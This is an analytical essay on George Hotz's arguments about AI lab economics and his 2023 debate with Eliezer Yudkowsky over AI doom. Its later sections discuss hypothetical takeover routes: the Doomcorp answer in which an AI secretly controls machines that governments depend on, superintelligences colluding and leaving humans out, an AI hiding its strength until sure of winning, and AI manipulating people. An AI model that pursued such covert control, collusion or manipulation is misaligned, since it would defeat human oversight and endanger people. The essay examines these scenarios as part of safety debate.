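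Hotz does not expect the companies between the labs and the users to do better. In a June 2025 interview summarised by TBPN Digest, he argued that businesses such as Cursor, which sells a coding tool, and Character AI, which sells chatbot characters, capture no lasting value.

A split market seems the most likely result. A Letter a Day, a newsletter, predicts that open models will handle the great majority of AI use while closed labs keep a premium segment, including regulated industries and agents that must work reliably for a long time. It expects the labs' pricing power to shrink even there. That outcome would resemble the bottom row of the table. Whether it supports a $2 trillion valuation depends on the size of the premium segment.

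Hotz's forecast that the labs will not profit has two weak points. First, cheap open models exist because companies keep paying to train them, and those companies need a reason to continue. Alibaba can earn the money back by selling cloud computing, but a company that sells only models cannot. Second, if a few labs own most of the world's computers, they can charge for computing even when the models are free. Hotz founded the tiny corp to prevent that concentration, so his forecast depends partly on the success of efforts like his own.

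### Doom as a sales pitch

The title of Hotz's post of 21 June 2026, *The Doom Justifies the Valuation*, states his claim about motive. Anyone who warns that a product could end the world is also saying that it will be extremely powerful. If an investor sees a 5% chance that a lab will build something worth $40 trillion, that chance alone is worth $2 trillion, however much money the lab is losing now. On this account, a frightening story about AI can raise a lab's value just as a hopeful one can.

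He may be right about the effect, but a motive for giving a warning does not make the warning false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, and fire is still a real danger. If you put the chance of doom at 10% and believe the labs would warn of it whether or not it was real, their warnings are not evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall to zero. You would have to judge the danger from the arguments, whose soundness does not depend on who makes them.

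The claim about motive also fails to explain Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person who predicts doom. He sells no models and wants the labs to stop building more powerful ones, which would destroy most of the labs' value. His institute depends on donations, so it may benefit from fear, but it doesn't benefit from any lab's high valuation. Hotz has also speculated about the end of humanity, though he had no lab to promote. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, from 2023, he says the most obvious way this could happen is "wire heading", with people amusing themselves to death in front of an infinite TikTok.

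In July 2026 Hotz also criticized the idea that anyone who does not get rich from AI now will belong to a permanent underclass. He called it "negative valence hype", said it was untrue, and thought it was mostly designed to make people feel bad and move to San Francisco.

Yet six months earlier he had treated the underclass as a real danger. In *You have three minutes to escape the perpetual underclass*, published on 17 January, he imagined a future in which machines do all the work and people without power have nothing to bargain with. Savings would not help, because money would buy nothing in a "neofeudal world". He urged people in the technology industry to stop taking part, writing, "If you participate, we all lose." In the March essay he also warned of a permanent underclass, there as a result of closed AI.

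Hotz told readers not to join the race in both January and July, but his reason changed. In January he argued that nobody could escape alone, and in July that there was nothing to escape from. He had twice used the fear to argue against the labs before he called it hype, so it has uses other than raising their valuations.

One Hacker News reader called the January advice the ultimate prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting even though everyone would do better by cooperating. An engineer who resigns gives up a salary, and the lab hires someone else. Another reader questioned the forecast, arguing that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed and that people have always moved to new tasks when machines took over old ones. That has generally been true so far, but it may stop being true if machines can also learn the new tasks and do them more cheaply.

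*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, on the blog No Set Gauge, makes a serious case for the fear, and Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the steps. Once AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can rise through a good job or a good idea. Everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI, so everyone's savings grow at the same rate. If one person starts with $1 million and another with $10,000, and both sums grow by 20% a year, after ten years they have about $6.2 million and $62,000. Both are much richer, but the first still has a hundred times as much as the second. Taxes, gifts or new kinds of work could change that, but an accusation about the labs' motives does not answer the argument.

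Hotz also has a financial interest in open models. In 2023 Latent Space called his company's tinybox a "luxury AI computer", and few people would buy one without good models to run on it. He also owned AMD shares, and in 2026 he sought money to serve models to paying customers. That business would make the tiny corp one of the competing hosts that keep $0.20 a review. These interests don't refute his case for open models, just as the labs' interests don't refute the case for doom.

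### Learning to use coding models

The economic claim depends on the assumption that AI creates a lot of value. Programming is one of the main things customers pay the labs for, but Hotz took years to accept that the models were much use for it. In 2023 he refused to use them. As late as 2026, he wrote in *The Eternal Sloptember* that "agents cannot program".

In the July post he conceded that he might have been too harsh. He described working with the models as a new skill that he was getting better at, and said they gave him "some boost". He still complained that they can increase mental fatigue, so a programmer has to be careful with them. He also thought that software made by prompting an AI without checking the code closely was still "slop", and he asked where all the new software was if programmers had really become so much more productive.

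The question is reasonable, though some of the new software may be hard to see because people can now make small tools for themselves that they never publish. A programmer who becomes a little faster with a tool also has no particular reason to pay much for it, especially when an open model gives most of the same help. Four months later, Hotz wrote that Gemini Neon, a closed model that Google sells access to, could write tinygrad's kernels better than he could.

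## The case against doom and the debate with Yudkowsky

Even if the labs profit from talk of doom, the argument for doom could still be sound. Hotz debated that argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky on 15 August 2023, live on Twitter and YouTube, for about 90 minutes. Dwarkesh Patel moderated. Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) lists 202,000 views for the video.

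Hotz and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal from the start. Hotz accepted orthogonality, the idea that an intelligent machine need not be kind, and he accepted that an AI could improve itself. But he denied that an AI on a server farm could do so overnight and then kill everyone with microscopic diamond robots. He called that an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

### Speed

Hotz came to the debate to argue that a foom would not happen within ten years. If AI improves slowly, people can see trouble coming, decide when to shut a system down, defend themselves with other AIs and make progress on alignment.

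Yudkowsky answered that doom requires only a large enough gap in ability between AI and people, however long the gap takes to open. He thought the end point was much easier to predict than the date, and that nobody would know when to shut a superintelligence down because nobody would know exactly when it was about to arrive. When Hotz said that time would let researchers solve alignment, Yudkowsky laughed and said he had seen the people working on it. Hotz said several times that they had agreed there would be no foom, but Yudkowsky had agreed only that his case did not depend on one.

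The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), Hotz quantified the slow rise he expected. He estimated that the world's machines had 2 zettaflops (2 million petaflops) of combined computing power and that its people had 160,000 zettaflops, based on his usual figure of 20 petaflops per brain. The machines' computing power would have to double about 16 times to match that. He assumed one doubling every four years, which means machines would catch up around 2087.

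That date depends heavily on the doubling time. If the world's computing power doubles every year, the machines catch up in 2039. Total computing power is also a poor guide to who would win a conflict because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate, people are bad at combining their brainpower. A single AI could be better than any group of people at designing chips or weapons long before machines did most of the world's computing.

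Hotz ended the post by imagining an economy that doubles every two years, and wrote that it "sounds awesome". It would be 32 times larger after one decade and about a thousand times larger after two decades. That growth is slow compared with a foom, but very fast for a government that takes several years to pass a law.

Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, thought that Hotz lost, and noted that OpenAI had gone from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in a few years. Yet his one reason for hope is close to Hotz's. He argues that hardly anything works the first time, so early attempts by AI to do serious harm would probably fail visibly, and governments would react. This is a better argument than Hotz's forecast of slow growth, because it could hold even if progress is fast. It would fail if an AI waited until it was confident of winning, as Yudkowsky expects.

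### What intelligence can do

Hotz also doubted that intelligence gives as much power over the physical world as Yudkowsky thinks. He said designing a working nanobot is a hard search problem. When Yudkowsky repeatedly asked why it would be hard for a superintelligence, Hotz kept answering that people cannot do it.

He made the point better in his post, where he compared the problem to cracking AES, a standard method of encryption. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every key of the shortest version. No known method is much faster, so some searches probably are too hard even for a superintelligence. Unlike chemistry, though, AES was designed to have no shortcuts. Bacteria are microscopic machines that copy themselves, and evolution found them without intelligence.

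AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, partly supported each man's argument. Hotz said that it had learned from data rather than working the shapes out from the laws of physics, so a superintelligence would also need data, which takes time to collect. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaFold had used only existing data and had needed no new experiments. Both statements are true, so how much an AI could do without slow laboratory work depends on the field and on what people have already measured.

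Hotz raised another physical objection on the Lex Fridman Podcast six weeks before the debate. Every living thing can reproduce without a factory, but a robot needs microchips, and microchips need a fabrication plant. He expected people to build superintelligence long before they built machines that could survive in the wild, so an AI that destroyed civilisation would probably die out too. An AI would therefore have a reason to keep factories running and to keep people alive, but only until robots could do the work. In the debate Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence could build with biology instead of silicon.

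Hotz thought that people were already stronger than Yudkowsky allowed, since a person with a computer can do far more than a person alone. He called companies and governments superintelligences. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that an ordinary person can often point out their mistakes. As an example, they discussed a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. Hotz said the team would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky replied that no group of people, however much they practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15.

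The example shows that adding people does not always close a gap in ability. Chess favours Yudkowsky's argument, though, because both sides start with equal pieces and everything that matters is on the board. In a real conflict, people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations.

### Brains and the Landauer limit

Hotz suggested that physics leaves little room to improve on the brain. He put the brain's energy use close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Yudkowsky guessed that the brain used about a million times that minimum.

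A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. In the debate Hotz put its speed at 10¹⁶ operations a second, half his usual estimate, which works out to 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. At body temperature the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so the brain uses roughly 700,000 times the minimum, which is close to Yudkowsky's guess.

The calculation assumes that each operation erases one bit. An operation on long numbers could erase many more, but even at 1,000 bits per operation the brain would use about 700 times the minimum energy. The number of operations is also very uncertain. At 1,000 bits each, the brain would reach the minimum only if it performed about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, 700 times as many as Hotz said.

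He was right that brains are more efficient than chips. An Nvidia A100 draws about 400 watts for 312 teraflops, or 1.3 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, which is some 640 times what the brain uses on these figures. But efficiency doesn't limit how much energy a machine can use. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses 50 million times as much power as a brain. If all of that power ran A100s, they would perform as many operations as 78,000 brains. Even a brain at the Landauer limit would be limited to 20 watts.

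### Would the AIs leave people alone?

Hotz did not see why a superintelligence would attack people first. He argued that people would fight back with AIs of their own, while Jupiter has far more material and nobody to defend it. Yudkowsky answered that people would be an early target because they could build a rival superintelligence. An AI might want to disarm them even if it had no use for their atoms.

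Patel asked what would stop the AIs from coming back for the Earth after they had used up the easier resources. Hotz, who had in mind something like a thousand years, said this would take so long that it was a problem for future generations. His own growth rate, a doubling every two years, gives a much shorter time. Everything people have made weighs about 10¹⁵ kilograms, and Jupiter weighs about 2 × 10²⁷. Getting from one to the other takes 41 doublings, or 82 years. Physical obstacles would surely slow this down, but for it to take a thousand years, growth would have to become much slower than the growth Hotz called awesome.

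His main reason for optimism was that the AIs would fight one another. Yudkowsky expected them to make a deal among themselves and leave people out of it. Hotz replied that they could not trust each other enough, and he used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why. In this game, two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Typical payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
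|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. Hotz wrote that he was "99% sure" that two complex systems in the real world, with limited time, could not escape this outcome.

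Computer programs that can read each other's code have a known way to avoid mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes a program called FairBot. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects, so a program that always defects cannot exploit it.

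When two FairBots meet, each seems unable to cooperate until the other does. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. If a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the theorem implies that the system can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find that proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. This can be proved from the code, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

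The original result allowed the programs to search for proofs without a time limit. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that programs with a limited search can cooperate too, if the limit is high enough.

Hotz knew of this research and thought it had no practical use. He expects AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", and nobody can prove much about what billions of learned numbers will do. He also said he would never show his source code to someone he was negotiating with. Even if an AI did show its code, the other side would have to trust that it was really running that code.

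An AI could avoid some of these problems by sending a short, readable program to negotiate for it, but the other side would then have to trust the AI to honour the result. Special hardware can certify which program a machine is running, if its makers build it honestly and keep it secure. Locked hardware can be broken into, though, and Hotz became famous for doing so. He is probably right that the proofs alone will not produce a reliable pact between rival AIs.

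But cooperation does not need a proof. Most rivals meet more than once, so a player who defects can expect to be punished later. With the payoffs in the table, suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Neither player gains by defecting as long as there is at least a 50% chance of another round after each one. Countries and companies that distrust each other keep many agreements this way. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* also points out that AIs could negotiate much better than people even if they could not make unbreakable pacts.

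Patel asked why any of this would save people, and Hotz had no good answer. A war between superintelligences could easily kill the bystanders. People would be safer if some of the AIs fought on their side, but those AIs would have to be loyal to them, which is what alignment is meant to achieve. Yudkowsky compared plans to play superintelligences off against one another to designs for perpetual motion machines. He argued that if no part of the system wants people to flourish, no arrangement of the parts will make them flourish.

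### Doomcorp and the infinite TikTok

Hotz has also challenged believers in doom to plan it themselves. *On George Hotz's doomcorp idea* paraphrases the challenge. A company called Doomcorp wants to end the world. It can build an AI far more capable than GPT-4 and put that AI in charge. How does the company end the world within 20 years?

The essay answers that the company could supply machines that many governments depend on and secretly keep control of them. It then considers a likely reply from Hotz, that there would be many suppliers and the others' machines would fight back. It argues that the AI could secretly gain control of those machines too.

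Doomcorp is a useful exercise because it makes people name the steps, which others can then look for ways to block. But it is a poor test of whether doom is possible. A beginner playing Stockfish can be confident he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him. However, people know how strong Stockfish is from millions of games, and they have no such record for a superintelligence.

Hotz's own fears sound bleaker than his debating position. When Fridman asked whether he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would almost surely kill everyone, he first said, "Yes, but maybe for a different reason." He thought people would amuse themselves to death. Once the intelligence behind a video feed equaled "a hundred humanities", he expected someone to build one that viewers could not look away from. He then softened this, saying that AI would destroy "everything we call society today" but that some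 people would survive and rebuild, probably with strong taboos against technology.

Hotz thought the danger came from people who would use a superintelligent AI to manipulate others, not from the AI's own goals. But he also told Fridman that such an AI could "completely manipulate you", which is hard to reconcile with his doubts about what intelligence can do. An AI that could manipulate anyone would not need nanobots, because it could get people to do its work.

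### How many links have to hold?

Hotz and Yudkowsky repeated themselves for much of the debate because they disagreed about what Hotz had to refute. Hotz argued as if doom required one particular sequence of events, so that refuting any step would show people were safe. Yudkowsky treated foom and nanobots as examples of how doom could happen, and thought it could also happen in other ways.

If doom needs four steps and one is impossible, the chance of doom is zero. But suppose a superintelligence has three independent ways to defeat humanity, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If Hotz shows that one is impossible, the chance falls only to 51%.

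Yudkowsky was right that his argument needs neither foom nor nanobots. But all the routes to doom require an AI far more capable than the people and other AIs that oppose it, so evidence that such a gap will not open counts against all of them. Hotz would have done better to concentrate on whether that gap will open. And if Yudkowsky can replace every route that a critic rules out, it becomes hard to say what evidence would change his mind.

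Miessler complained that the speakers never settled one disagreement before starting on the next, and he found Hotz's position hard to pin down. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* accuses Hotz of arguing that because things could turn out well, they will. It also says that Yudkowsky argued without much skill and passed over foom too quickly.

### The forecast so far

Hotz said in the debate that there would be no superintelligence within ten years (before August 2033). He was less sure about later dates, and said that superintelligence in 50 years would not surprise him. As evidence of his judgment, he cited his 2015 prediction that there would be no self-driving cars for ten years. By the time of the debate, Waymo was already carrying paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Hotz does not think this proves his prediction wrong. According to TBPN Digest, he said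 in June 2025 that Waymo had more than one human per car.

A third of the ten years has passed, and the forecast looks much less safe than it did in 2023. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

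In his post after the debate, Hotz had named Lean as a language that people rarely use because searching for programs in it is so hard. He attributed the difficulty to the problem itself, not to human weakness. The proof is strong evidence that an AI can succeed at a search that people have failed at for more than 160 years. This weakens the inference from "people can't do it" to "an AI can't do it", though it does not show that nanobots are possible.

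AI is also doing more of the work of building AI. Anthropic's 2026 report *When A.I. Builds Itself* discusses the possibility that AI is getting closer to designing and developing its own successor. The computer scientist Cal Newport was sceptical of it in an op-ed, which West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) recommends as essential reading. In November of that year, Hotz wrote that AI was now smarter than he was.

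None of this amounts to superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is already thinking about what comes after it. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, called the idea that it had arrived "laughable". He listed ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and counted at most two successes. But even Marcus, one of the two researchers Hotz now sides with, says only that superintelligence will most likely not come this decade, so Hotz could still be wrong in the more than three years that remain.

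Yudkowsky has not softened his position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They give no date, so they can't be proved wrong just by time passing, as Hotz could be. They want an international ban on developing superintelligence, with monitoring of powerful chips. In the 2023 debate, Yudkowsky agreed with Hotz that an international centre controlling AI chips sounded terrifying, but he wanted one anyway. The book suggests limiting anyone not monitored by inspectors to about eight of the best chips of 2024, a limit Hotz's exabox would exceed more than a hundredfold.
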